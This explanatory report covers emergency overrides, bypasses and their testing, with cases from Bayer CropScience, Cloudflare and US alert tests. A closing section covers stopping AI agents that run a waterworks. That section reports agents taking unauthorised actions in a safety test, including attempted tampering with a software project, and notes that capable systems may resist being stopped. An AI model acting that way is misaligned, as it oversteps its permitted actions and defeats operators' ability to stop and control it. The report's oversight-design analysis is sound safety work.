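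A thief who gets the envelope containing the emergency password has wide powers and avoids the usual checks. Splitting the password between two people makes theft harder but lockout more likely. If each person is independently unreachable 10% of the time, at least one of them is unreachable 19% of the time. Operators can also be locked out if somebody changes the password on the equipment but forgets to update the paper copy.

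Local physical controls need neither a network nor a password. In Ukraine, crews could close breakers by hand even though the intruders had wrecked the remote link. ICS-CERT advised companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against them, so the manual control must be able to block remote commands. For example, a crew might turn a switch at the substation to "local" before closing the breaker, so that an intruder can't reopen it remotely.

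The main drawback is that people must be on site. Suppose 27 substations need a visit and each takes 40 minutes, including the drive. Nine crews could finish in two hours, but three would need six. The crews also need radios or telephones to coordinate, because a crew that closes a breaker without knowing the state of the rest of the grid could overload a line or injure a colleague. Anyone who breaks into the substation can use the same controls, and stronger locks also slow down the crews, as Facebook found.

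Companies can avoid the BitLocker problem by keeping recovery keys offline. An administrator exports the keys from the directory, encrypts the file, stores it on a drive in a safe and keeps the password somewhere else. The drive must be readable on a computer that doesn't run the same security software as the others. Miller (2024), in *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage*, found that organisations that had not planned for key recovery faced an expensive hands-on repair. Planning wouldn't have removed all the manual work, though. A BitLocker recovery key has 48 digits, and if each repair takes ten minutes, 20 people need about 17 hours to fix 2,000 computers.

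The exported file could unlock every disk in the company, so losing it may be worse than losing any one computer. It also goes out of date as staff replace machines and keys. SANS and E-ISAC recommended storing clean copies of control software and settings in a similar way. A company would also need spare hardware to replace devices like those the intruders ruined in Ukraine.

Automatic reversal can undo a mistake without anyone having to reach the equipment. For a router, it might work as follows.

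1. An engineer sends a change with a ten-minute timer.
2. The router saves its old settings and applies the new ones.
3. The engineer signs in again over the changed network, checks that it works and confirms the change.
4. If no confirmation arrives in ten minutes, the router restores the old settings.

The router stores both the timer and the old settings, so if a change cuts off the engineer, no confirmation arrives and the router reverses the change when the timer runs out. This might have shortened Facebook's outage to minutes, but it is hard to be sure because the company hasn't published the command. A timer would not have helped a Windows computer that crashed while starting. It would have needed a different rule, such as loading the previous version of a file after three failed starts.

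Reversal fails if the engineer confirms too early. During Cloudflare's outage, the system produced a new configuration file every five minutes, and at first some files were good and others bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. An engineer who checked the network while it was working could have confirmed a harmful change.

A timer that reverses unconfirmed changes can also undo a correct one. Suppose an operator discovers intruders and closes all remote access, but the intruders have already cut the line that would carry the confirmation. When the timer runs out ten minutes later, remote access reopens and the intruders can get back in. An emergency stop should therefore be exempt from automatic reversal and stay in force until someone resets it, like the stop button on a machine.

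## Testing overrides and controlling bypasses

Normal operation never uses emergency controls, so a fault in one stays hidden until somebody tests it or needs it. Staff notice within minutes when a playout computer breaks, because the station uses it all day. But a shutdown valve may stand open for years, and it looks the same whether it can still close or has rusted in place. Similarly, an envelope holding an old password looks the same as one holding the current password.

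### How often a hidden fault will matter

Engineers express this risk as the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a protection won't work when an emergency calls for it. An interlock, for example, is an automatic control that blocks an action while conditions are unsafe. If it has one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, with no second set to take over, engineers call it a single channel. Its average probability of failure on demand is roughly:

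failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

The failure rate includes only dangerous faults that nothing reveals between tests. Such a fault can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test finds it. With 2 failures per million hours and one test a year, the formula gives:

0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0088

The interlock would fail in about one in 114 emergencies. The risk is close to zero just after a test and about twice the average just before the next one.

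More frequent testing lowers this figure, but engineers often have to switch the protection off to test it. The table shows the effect if each test takes two hours and the plant keeps running.

| Time between tests | Risk from hidden faults | Risk from switching off to test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0088 | 0.0002 | 0.0090 |
| 3 months | 0.0022 | 0.0009 | 0.0031 |
| 2 months | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
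| 1 month | 0.0007 | 0.0027 | 0.0035 |
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.0119 | 0.0121 |

Testing every two months works best here. Weekly testing is worse than yearly testing because it leaves the interlock switched off more than 1% of the time.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. An engineer might send a false signal to the logic unit and watch it issue the command to close, without checking whether the sensor can detect heat or the valve can move. If the yearly test can find only 80% of faults, and the rest remain until a ten-yearly overhaul, the average rises from 0.0088 to about 0.025. Channel 4's rehearsals at its standby site had the same weakness.

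### What a bypass does to the figure

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection in process plants, grades protective functions by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. For functions needed in emergencies no more than once a year, SIL 1 means an average probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1. SIL 2 means between 0.001 and 0.01, and each further level, up to SIL 4, is ten times stricter. The standard also has requirements for design and software, so a function can't qualify for a level on its failure probability alone.

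At 0.0088, the interlock is in the SIL 2 range, though only just. If operators bypass it for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, it is certain to fail in any emergency during those hours:

(0.99 × 0.0088) + (0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.019

This puts the interlock in the SIL 1 range. It now fails in about one emergency in 54, although none of its parts has become less reliable. Even 11 hours of bypass a year would take it out of the SIL 2 range.

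The calculation treats emergencies as equally likely at any hour. But operators often want a bypass during a restart, when temperatures and flows are far from normal and emergencies are more likely. If a fifth of emergencies happen during restarts, and operators always bypass the interlock then, it will fail in about 21% of emergencies. That exceeds the SIL 1 limit, even if restarts take up only 1% of the year.

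### Keeping a bypass under control

Plants sometimes need bypasses. A technician who replaces a temperature sensor on a running chemical vessel may have to disable the interlock that depends on it, because unplugging the sensor would otherwise shut down the plant. IEC 61511 therefore permits bypasses under certain conditions.

The technician first needs permission, which should come from someone who understands what the interlock prevents and isn't under pressure to get the plant running. The bypass must also have a time limit. A timer could end it automatically, but if the work overran, the interlock would come back on while the sensor was still disconnected and shut the plant down. An alarm when the time runs out avoids that, though staff may silence it and carry on working.

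Operators must know from an alarm or a written procedure that the bypass is in force, and the plant must log it. This matters most at shift changes, when the people who know about the bypass leave.

The plant also needs substitute protection, and a hazard analysis must show that it reduces the risk enough. A second worker might watch a temperature gauge on the vessel and close the feed valve if the reading reaches a set limit. This is adequate only if the worker has time to act. If the temperature can go from normal to dangerous in two minutes, a reading every ten minutes is too infrequent.

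Finally, someone has to remove the bypass and check that the interlock works again. If an engineer forgets to remove the bypass, the interlock stays out of action, like the radio station's alert receiver when the cable around it is left in place.

### Bayer CropScience, 28 August 2008

Operators at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, had become used to bypassing an interlock during restarts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) gives the fullest account of the explosion that followed.

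The plant made methomyl, a toxic insecticide, and some of it ended up in waste liquid. The plant broke down this methomyl in a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel called the residue treater, then burned the liquid as boiler fuel. Operators were supposed to put clean solvent in the vessel, circulate it and heat it to about 135°C before letting in any waste. In hot solvent, the methomyl broke down about as fast as it arrived, but in a cold vessel it would build up and could then react all at once. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

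The heater had trouble reaching the required temperature, and more than one operator told investigators that it stopped at about 130°C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock once the solvent was within five to ten degrees of the target, and the heat of the reaction raised it the rest of the way. This worked because the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent to dilute the waste.

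In August 2008 the plant was restarting the unit with a new control system and a new residue treater. Staff skipped the solvent fill and the heating. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some had done before, and the programmers had also left the flow interlock bypassed. Faults further up the line, including a missing valve, had raised the methomyl content of the waste from the normal level of about 22% to as much as 40%.

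| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:00 a.m. | An operator opens the feed valve, and waste starts to fill a nearly empty vessel |
| 6:00 a.m. | The shift changes, and nobody tells the new crew that the vessel is filling |
| 7:00 a.m. | Nobody takes the daily sample from the vessel |
| 6:14 p.m. | Staff start the circulation pump, with the liquid at 60 to 65°C |
| 6:38 p.m. | The temperature begins a steady rise |
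| 10:21 p.m. | Circulation stops, and the liquid reaches 141°C within three minutes |
| 10:25 p.m. | A pressure alarm sounds, and the operator sends two workers to check for a blocked vent |
| 10:33 p.m. | The vessel explodes |

The operator had seen the temperature rise and thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat came from the methomyl and another chemical in the waste. Both workers sent to check the vent died, one 41 days later. Authorities told about 40,000 residents to stay indoors for more than three hours. Debris also struck the steel shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate but did not damage the tank. The same chemical killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

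The operators' earlier success with the bypass had misled them. The temperature interlock checked that the vessel was fully heated, but it also stopped anyone from feeding waste into an empty vessel, because an empty vessel could not be hot. Operators who bypassed it to get round a weak heater lost that protection too, but this did no harm as long as they remembered to add the solvent.

The US edition of IEC 61511 calls for a key lock or password on bypass switches, and Bayer had a password for bypassing safety interlocks. But supervisors commonly stayed signed in during restarts so that operators could disable protections they found troublesome. Bayer's new control system also showed the status of every safety interlock in colour on the operators' console, but this can't have helped much, since the operators already knew about the temperature bypass and thought it normal.

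The procedures relied on laboratory samples as a further check. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered this check inadequate, partly because each result took more than an hour. That was too slow for the last few minutes, but the vessel took about 14 hours to fill, so a sample taken at 7 a.m. would have left staff most of the day to stop the feed.

Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis assumed that the interlocks would be working. The analysis team gave the vessel no further protection, even though the original designers had concluded that no relief system could save it if the methomyl concentration went above the design limit. The board recommended that Bayer's analyses examine deliberate bypassing of interlocks. Repairing the heater would have been just as important, because it would have removed the operators' reason for the bypass.

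### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

The formula for probability of failure on demand describes parts that wear out. A software error can be present from the first day, and a yearly test won't find it if the test never runs the faulty line of code. An error of this kind disrupted the internet company Cloudflare two weeks after its customers had lost access to their dashboard.

Cloudflare's firewall checks web requests against sets of rules. Most rules have a simple action, such as blocking or logging a request, but an "execute" rule runs another set of rules. Cloudflare also has a killswitch, a bypass in this report's terms, that can quickly disable a rule that is causing problems.

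That morning, Cloudflare (2025) was increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so engineers decided to turn it off with the killswitch. It ran through an "execute" rule, and nobody had used the killswitch on that type of rule before.

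The killswitch skipped the rule, as it should have. A later piece of code tried to read the skipped rule's results, which did not exist, and stopped with an error. Websites that used both the older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of firewall rules returned error pages. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic the company handled.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within about a minute. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 after automatic alerts. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later, 25 minutes after the trouble began. The error had been in the code for years. Cloudflare's newer software, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake, kept working.

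The engineers had followed a written procedure that had worked in several earlier incidents. Those successes were good evidence that the procedure worked for the kinds of rule involved, but not for "execute" rules. A better test would apply the killswitch to every kind of rule on a copy of the system and then send ordinary requests through it. The killswitch did stop the rule, so checking only for that would have missed the fault.

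Cloudflare released the larger size limit gradually, but its killswitch used a system that updates every server within seconds, which widened the damage. Disabling the tool on 5 December was not urgent, so engineers could have tried it on a few servers first. Cloudflare has since said that it will add gradual release and health checks for such settings, and make its software fall back to a known good state when a configuration file is faulty. It will still need a fast route for emergencies, such as a rule that is blocking legitimate visitors around the world.

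The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) nevertheless defends killswitches, because systems eventually behave unexpectedly and operators then need several ways to change them. Cloudflare's earlier successes with killswitches are a good reason to keep them, and the outage is a reason to test them more thoroughly.

### What the nationwide alert tests found

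Few emergency overrides are tested on as large a scale as the EAS. FEMA sends a test message nationwide, and participants report to the FCC whether they received it and passed it on. In the first test, in 2011, 82% of participants received the message, according to Media Confidential's *Nat'l EAS Test Reveals Areas For Improvement* (2016). The table gives results from four later tests.

| Test | Received the message | Retransmitted it | How FEMA sent it |
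|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 94% (early figure) | 85% (early figure) | Over the air and by internet |
| 2019 | 82.5% | 79.8% | Over the air only |
| 2021 | 89.3% | 87.1% | Over the air only |
| 2023 | 96.6% | 93.6% | Over the air and by internet |

The 2019 test didn't use the internet feed, so the drop that year doesn't necessarily mean that stations had become careless. It is fairer to compare 2019 with 2011, when FEMA also sent the message only over the air. Over-the-air receipt barely improved in the eight years between those tests, then rose by almost seven points in 2021. Radio World's *FCC Hopes to Fortify EAS in U.S. Territories* reports that the FCC concluded the further rise in 2023 was probably due to the return of the internet feed.

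In 2019, 2021 and 2023, about 97% of the participants that received the message also retransmitted it (the second column divided by the first). Most failures therefore happened before the message reached the station's own switch.

In the over-the-air tests, some of these failures began at the primary entry points, the specially equipped stations that broadcast national messages first. Twelve of them reported problems in 2019, and seven of 76 did in 2021, according to Communications Daily's *2021 US EAS Test an Improvement but Has PEP Issues* (2022). A fault at one of these stations can cause every station that monitors it to miss the message.

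Other failures had local causes. TV Technology's *Aug. 11 Is the Next National EAS Test* lists misconfigured equipment, poor audio, trouble with monitored stations and wrong clocks among the problems of 2019, and 20 participants blamed lightning. Audio was still a common complaint in 2021. Several stations in eastern Washington state relayed a message with little or no sound, according to the Kansas Association of Broadcasters' *National EAS Test Showed Improvement, FCC Says*. A station can retransmit the codes correctly even when the message is inaudible, so the retransmission rate overstates how many people could have heard a warning.

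In the October 2023 test of the Emergency Alert System (EAS), 95% of participants with fully updated equipment retransmitted the message, compared with 85% of those whose software the manufacturer no longer supported, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *EAS Test Report Released For October 2023 Event*. Old software may not explain the whole difference, since a station that neglects updates may also neglect its aerial. Internet faults made up only 6.1% of the problems with receiving the alert, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report Notes Internet Failures in Emergency Alert Test* (2024).

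Radio & Television Business Report also gives retransmission rates far below the national average for the Northern Mariana Islands (20%) and Guam (33.3%). These rates equal one-fifth and one-third, which suggests that only a few stations reported, so one repair could change either rate a lot. But on a small island with few stations, each failure removes a large part of the warning system.

The FCC requires all participants to report, but only 75.3% did in 2021, down from 78.6% in 2019. The true rate of receipt in 2021 was between about 67%, if none of the missing quarter received the message, and the published rate, if they performed as well as the rest. Stations that don't file their forms seem unlikely to be the best maintained, so the published rate may be too high.

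A test can also reveal faults that do not show in the percentages of stations that received and retransmitted the alert. In 2017, FEMA sent the test message both over the air and over the internet, but many stations checked the internet feed only once a minute. If the over-the-air version arrived between checks, the receiver broadcast it at once, with poorer sound and generic text. TV Technology's *National EAS Test Results Look Positive, But There Are Issues* reported an equipment maker's estimate that this affected about half of television stations. The FCC has since given the internet version priority.

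### The test of 17 November 2026

FEMA held the next nationwide test at about 2:20 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November 2026. It went to radio and television but not to mobile phones, and normal programmes were back by 2:21. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the test smooth, according to CNN's *‘This is only a test’* (2026), but this early impression can't replace the participants' reports. Participants had until 19 November to file a first report and have until 4 January 2027 to file the detailed one, according to the Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *FCC announces nationwide EAS test Nov. 17* (2026). The FCC has not yet published any results, and it took almost nine months to publish those of the previous test.

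The previous test, the seventh, took place on 4 October 2023, according to FEMA's *IPAWS National Test*. CNN also gave October 2023, but TV Technology called the 2026 test the first since 2022. FEMA lists the August 2021 test as the sixth, so there was none in 2022.

The law requires a test at least once every three years, and this one came about six weeks after the third anniversary of the previous test. Officials had chosen November to avoid alarming people just before the midterm elections. But the test followed a large software outage and a nationwide halt to flights, and rumours spread online that the test was part of something worse. FEMA posted a denial the day before the test.

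Participants knew the date two months ahead. TV Technology (2026) reported that the FCC also advised them to update their software, check which stations they were monitoring and confirm that their equipment could process the test code. This advice is useful because it prompts repairs, but it also means that the test measures equipment shortly after maintenance, when hidden faults are rarest. Results would probably be worse without notice. The FCC could estimate the difference by asking a random sample of stations to run a local test at short notice, which would avoid interrupting programmes nationwide.

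Silicondust, which makes television receivers, asked for stations to switch off encryption on their newest broadcast format before and during the test, because some of its devices can't decode encrypted broadcasts in that format. The National Association of Broadcasters replied that a test should copy real emergency conditions as closely as possible, and that stations would leave encryption on in an emergency, according to TV Technology.

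The broadcasters have the better argument about the test, because lifting encryption for one afternoon would hide the barrier it creates. Silicondust has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it is right that viewers with those devices would also miss a real alert on the encrypted channels. The FCC is unlikely to learn from its reporting forms how many people that affects, because stations report what they received and sent, not whether viewers' televisions could show the alert.

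## Stopping AI systems that operate equipment and services

An AI agent is a system in which a model, such as one behind a chatbot, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools with little human supervision. When an agent operates equipment, an override may have to reach parts that belong to several organisations.

Perez separates the model from the program that runs it. The model only produces text, such as a request to run a pump at 80% speed. The program holds the password and sends the command that speeds up the pump. Because the program is conventional software, an engineer can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. But the developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure operator can often stop only the part that each controls. Halting the agent also doesn't cancel tasks it has scheduled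 or instructions it has already sent.

### An agent that sets pump speeds

Suppose a waterworks pumps treated water up to a hilltop reservoir, which supplies a town by gravity. An AI agent sets the pump speeds to use electricity when it is cheapest. At 10 p.m. the agent misreads the prices and sends the pump controller, a small computer beside the pumps, a schedule that runs them at full speed until morning. The pumps deliver 500 cubic metres an hour, while the town uses 100 at night. The reservoir holds 1,800 cubic metres and has room for another 1,200, so it will be full in:

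1,200 ÷ (500 − 100) = 3 hours

An engineer notices the mistake within minutes and halts the agent. The controller still has the schedule, so the reservoir overflows at about 1 a.m.

Stopping the pumps would prevent the overflow, but the reservoir would be empty by about 8:30 a.m., because the town would use about 800 cubic metres by 6 a.m. and then 400 an hour as people got up. Once the pressure fell, dirty groundwater could seep into the pipes through leaks. Stopped pumps are therefore a safe state for one night at most. An abrupt stop can also send a pressure surge along the main and burst it, so the controller should slow the pumps gradually.

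The table lists what staff must stop and who holds each control. The division of ownership is invented, but a real one could easily be as complicated.

| Part | Who controls it | What to do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands reaching the pumps | Operator on site | Turn a switch on the controller from "remote" to "local" | The pumps keep following the agent |
| Stored schedule | Water company's control engineer | Delete it | It resumes when someone returns the switch to "remote" |
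| Agent's credentials | Water company's IT department | Revoke them and end open sessions | A second copy of the program keeps sending commands |
| Agent program | Software contractor | Halt it and cancel its scheduled tasks | It restarts by itself |
| Model | AI company | Cut the waterworks' connection to it | It keeps answering the program's requests |

Other equipment has to keep running:

- the pumps, under a simple rule that starts them when the reservoir is 60% full and stops them at 90%
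- the chlorine dosing, in proportion to the flow
- the level and pressure sensors, with their alarms
- the devices that stop a pump if the pressure is too high or its inlet runs dry
- the logs, which staff will need to find out what happened.

The operator should turn the switch first, because the controller is the last point every command passes through. This takeover keeps the town supplied with water, so the other steps can wait for people who may be asleep or work for another company. If the IT department acted first, the stored schedule would still run, and any session already open might last until it expired.

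A better design would make each command expire. If the controller accepted commands covering no more than the next 30 minutes and then returned to its simple rule, the agent's mistake would add about 200 cubic metres to the reservoir and no water would overflow. The same design would help if the model became unavailable without warning, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. However, a network fault lasting more than 30 minutes would also end the agent's control and the electricity savings.

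Sending an AI agent a message is a poor way to stop it. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A capable system may also resist being stopped, so the stop controls should not depend on its cooperation.

### Government advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that a government-backed safety assessment in July found 19 instances, in 10 test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The most serious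 was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project.

The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, besides ending the AI process, staff may need to restrict the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its communications with the model. At the waterworks, a firewall rule prepared in advance could do both without a call to the contractor or the AI company. The pumps would still need the expiring commands or the local switch, because a firewall can't cancel a schedule that the controller has already stored.

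Much of the advice aims to make such a stop narrower and easier. Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can revoke its access without locking out people or other systems. Its credentials should cover only what it needs and expire as soon as is practical. The NCSC counts every password, key and open session an agent can use as part of its "blast radius", the damage it could do. An agent that can set pump speeds has a smaller blast radius if it can't reach the chlorine controls.

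The NCSC also recommends naming the people responsible for an agent, monitoring it in real time and protecting its logs from alteration. It suggests starting experiments in office hours, when more staff are available, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved to work. This is good advice for a waterworks, since the schedule in the example went out when most of the people who could stop the agent had just gone home.

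Instructions to the agent are not enough alone. The NCSC warns that an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when its software condenses earlier text to save space. Organisations should repeat critical instructions and enforce them technically. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in response to the incidents that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough.

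A buyer may struggle to find out what stop controls an agent has. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents that found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related items. The waterworks should therefore ask for a stop control in its contract and test it before the agent operates a pump.

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the NCSC, addressed the use of AI with industrial equipment in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance says that large language models, which power most chatbots and many agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings because they can produce plausible but false information. It says that simpler predictive models are usually used near the equipment, while language models are more typical of office tasks, such as planning work from exported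 data.

The waterworks could follow the guidance and still use an agent to choose pump speeds that save electricity, since that is not in itself a safety decision. Separate equipment would have to guard against dangerous pressure, because judging whether pressure is dangerous is a safety decision. The waterworks would first have to check whether an established technology would do instead of AI, as CISA and its partners ask owners to. Later guidance on agents from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries also suggests considering lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks. A timer that runs the pumps when electricity is cheap might provide most of the savings.

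The industrial guidance also recommends that owners agree on responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any contractors. At the waterworks, that agreement should cover every row of the table and include a telephone number that somebody answers at night.

### Conventional safety functions around the AI

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 document from two international standards bodies on AI in safety-related functions. The document covers the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

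At the waterworks, these could include limits on pump speed and on how fast it may change, a pressure switch that stops the pumps, and a float that stops them before the reservoir overflows. They all work without information about why the agent chose a speed. Engineers can test each one in the ordinary way, for example by lifting the float and watching the pumps stop. The float would have prevented the 1 a.m. overflow even if everyone had been asleep.

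This approach doesn't rely on a model to notice danger. In a test that Perez cites, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised the danger in only 13.4% of unsafe physical situations. Newer models may do much better, but a pressure switch costs little and works whether or not the model recognises the danger.

However, an AI controller could trigger a safety function more often than its designers expected. The interlock in the earlier testing example, tested once a year, had an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0088. Suppose a pressure switch is equally reliable, and each dangerous command causes an accident if the switch has failed.

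| Dangerous commands | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| One in ten years | About 1,100 years |
| Ten a year | About 60 years |

The yearly test usually finds a fault in the switch before the switch is needed if dangerous commands come once a decade, but usually not if they come ten times a year. An agent may issue dangerous commands more often than the old controller it replaces, so engineers can't assume that the existing protection is still adequate. They should count how often the agent triggers it, since frequent triggering is also a sign that something is wrong with the agent.

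Safety functions also need to be independent of the agent. If the agent and the reservoir alarm use the same level sensor, a stuck sensor gives both a false reading. The agent must also be unable to change the protective settings. Perez describes malicious software, later named Triton, that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

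Even with independent protection, an agent can cause harm without crossing any single limit. It could wear out the motors by starting and stopping them all day, or let the reservoir sink a little lower each night. For this reason, a person still has to watch the agent and be able to take over.

### Planned transfer of control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, deals with the controllability of AI systems. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it focuses on whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how engineers verify that all this works.

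A planned transfer at the waterworks might go as follows.

1. Two flow meters disagree, so the agent can't tell how much water the town is using.
2. The controller stops accepting new speeds from the agent and alerts the operator, showing the reservoir level, the pump speeds and the two readings.
3. The operator accepts control, and the controller records the time.
4. If nobody accepts within 15 minutes, the controller switches to its simple reservoir rule.
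5. After someone has repaired the meter, the operator hands control back deliberately.

The most important design question is how long a person has to take over. The reservoir took three hours to fill, so an operator who needs 45 minutes to reach the site could still take over in time. A pressure surge can burst a pipe in seconds, which is too fast for any handover. The waterworks therefore needs automatic safety functions for fast hazards and a planned handover to an operator for slow ones.

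Handovers can also fail when too many arrive at once, as when Waymo's remote staff faced a surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout. Suppose one operator supervises 20 pumping stations and a storm disrupts the sensors at all of them. If each handover takes 15 minutes, the last station waits almost five hours. Pumps can avoid this wait by switching to the simple rule when nobody answers, as long as the storm hasn't also damaged the level sensors that the rule needs.

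### Approval before each action, or supervision

An organisation can require a person to approve an agent's action before it happens (human-in-the-loop), or let the agent act while a person watches and overrides it if necessary (human-on-the-loop).

| | Approval before each action | Supervision and override |
|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The action doesn't happen | The action goes ahead |
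| Main cost | Staff time and delay | Some harm before anyone notices |
| Likely human failure | Approving without looking | Losing concentration |
| Suits | Rare actions with serious consequences | Frequent actions that staff can reverse |

If the waterworks agent adjusts the pumps every five minutes, it proposes 288 changes a day. At one minute each, reviewing them would take almost five hours of staff time, and the person checking would probably soon approve them by habit. Supervision takes less effort per change, but Perez notes that people's attention fades when they monitor a process that rarely needs their intervention.

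Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that people approve high-consequence decisions, such as restoring a failed service, and supervise steady operation. They would leave some tasks fully automatic, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. For the waterworks, this suggests that operators should supervise the agent's ordinary speed changes, and that the agent should need their approval to stop every pump or to restart the pumps after a burst main.

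The UK's AI Security Institute identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage in its test incident, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. This gives some support for keeping people involved, but one incident can't show whether approval or supervision works better.

Requiring approval for every action isn't always stricter than supervision. Suppose the agent lowers the pumps' output by 2% at a time. A person judging each change separately might approve them all because each looks reasonable, while a supervisor watching the reservoir level would see it falling. Perez cites a study of such gradual drift, in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. At one step every five minutes, that would give the operator about 18 minutes. The study didn't involve pumps, so the waterworks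 would have to measure its own warning time.

### A milder control than the emergency stop

Some designers argue for a further control that lets operators suspend the agent briefly and then resume it, because people hesitate to use a disruptive emergency stop. An operator who isn't sure that anything is wrong may wait for more evidence rather than shut down the waterworks, call out engineers and explain the decision afterwards. A brief suspension would make it easier to act early.

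Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends the process, from an intervention, which changes it for a limited time and then lets the AI continue. His main example is a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while small children pass, steer by hand for a while, or make it keep farther from a tree. At the waterworks, the operator might pause the agent for half an hour, set the speeds by hand, or cap them until morning.

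The harm done by stopping an agent could affect whether an operator intervenes. As an invented example, suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has made a serious mistake, which would do 100 units of harm. An emergency stop would do 20 units of harm, and a half-hour return to the simple reservoir rule would do 1. Either would prevent the harm from the mistake.

| Action | Expected loss |
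|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Emergency stop | 20 |
| Half-hour intervention | 1 |

An operator who has only the emergency stop does better to wait until the chance of a mistake exceeds 20%. With the milder control, acting makes sense once the chance exceeds 1%. Reluctance to press the emergency stop may therefore be sound judgement, and telling operators to be braver wouldn't fix it.

Real cases give the argument mixed support. Bayer's operators bypassed an interlock that got in the way of restarting the plant, which suggests that people avoid protections that slow them down. But pilots rarely abandon unstable approaches, even though this is already a limited intervention and they can circle round and land a few minutes later. At Davis station, pressing the escalator button would have taken passers-by almost no time or effort, and none of them did it. People also fail to act because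 they misjudge the danger, don't notice the control or expect things to turn out well.

None of these cases compares the two kinds of control directly. A waterworks could compare them in a simulator by giving one group of operators only an emergency stop and another group both controls, then introducing the same faults. The test should measure how soon people act and whether those with the milder control use the emergency stop too late. An operator might pause a faulty agent five times in one night without investigating the fault. After the second pause, the controller could stay in local control until an engineer has looked at the agent.

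The intervention control and the emergency stop also need different rules for resuming. Herrmann wants an intervention to end by itself, so that nobody can forget to restore normal operation. This works for a cap on pump speed, but it would be dangerous if a worker had opened the pump to clear a blockage. That job requires the latching emergency stop, so the two buttons should look different and be placed apart.

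### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his questions, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set.

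The models first screened out 187 incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. They then classified what had stopped the system in each remaining incident as a technical cut-off, a company decision, a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing. In about 80% of these incidents, roughly 970, nothing had stopped the system.

For those incidents, the models judged whether a stop would have been feasible and, where it was possible but absent, what was missing.

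| Type of harm or system | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|
| Informational, economic and societal harm, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores | Clear legal authority to use a stop |
| Physical harm, such as from vehicles and robots | The technical means to stop the system |
| Agentic systems | The technical means to stop the system |

The legal gap is consistent with Perez's separate survey of AI laws, which found that few require a way to stop the system. The results for physical harm and agents are more relevant to a waterworks, and suggest that its owner should install a working switch before writing rules about who may use it.

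How much to trust each finding depends partly on how often the models agreed. Perez reports their agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders always agree. The middle column below is derived from his figures.

| Question | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | About 83% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | About 63% | 0.46 |
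| Was a stop feasible, and what was missing? | 60% | About 41% | 0.32 |

Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is therefore more reliable than its kappa suggests. The findings about what was missing are weaker, because the models disagreed on two incidents in five and Perez used rules to settle them. Two language models may also share mistakes, so even full agreement wouldn't prove they were right.

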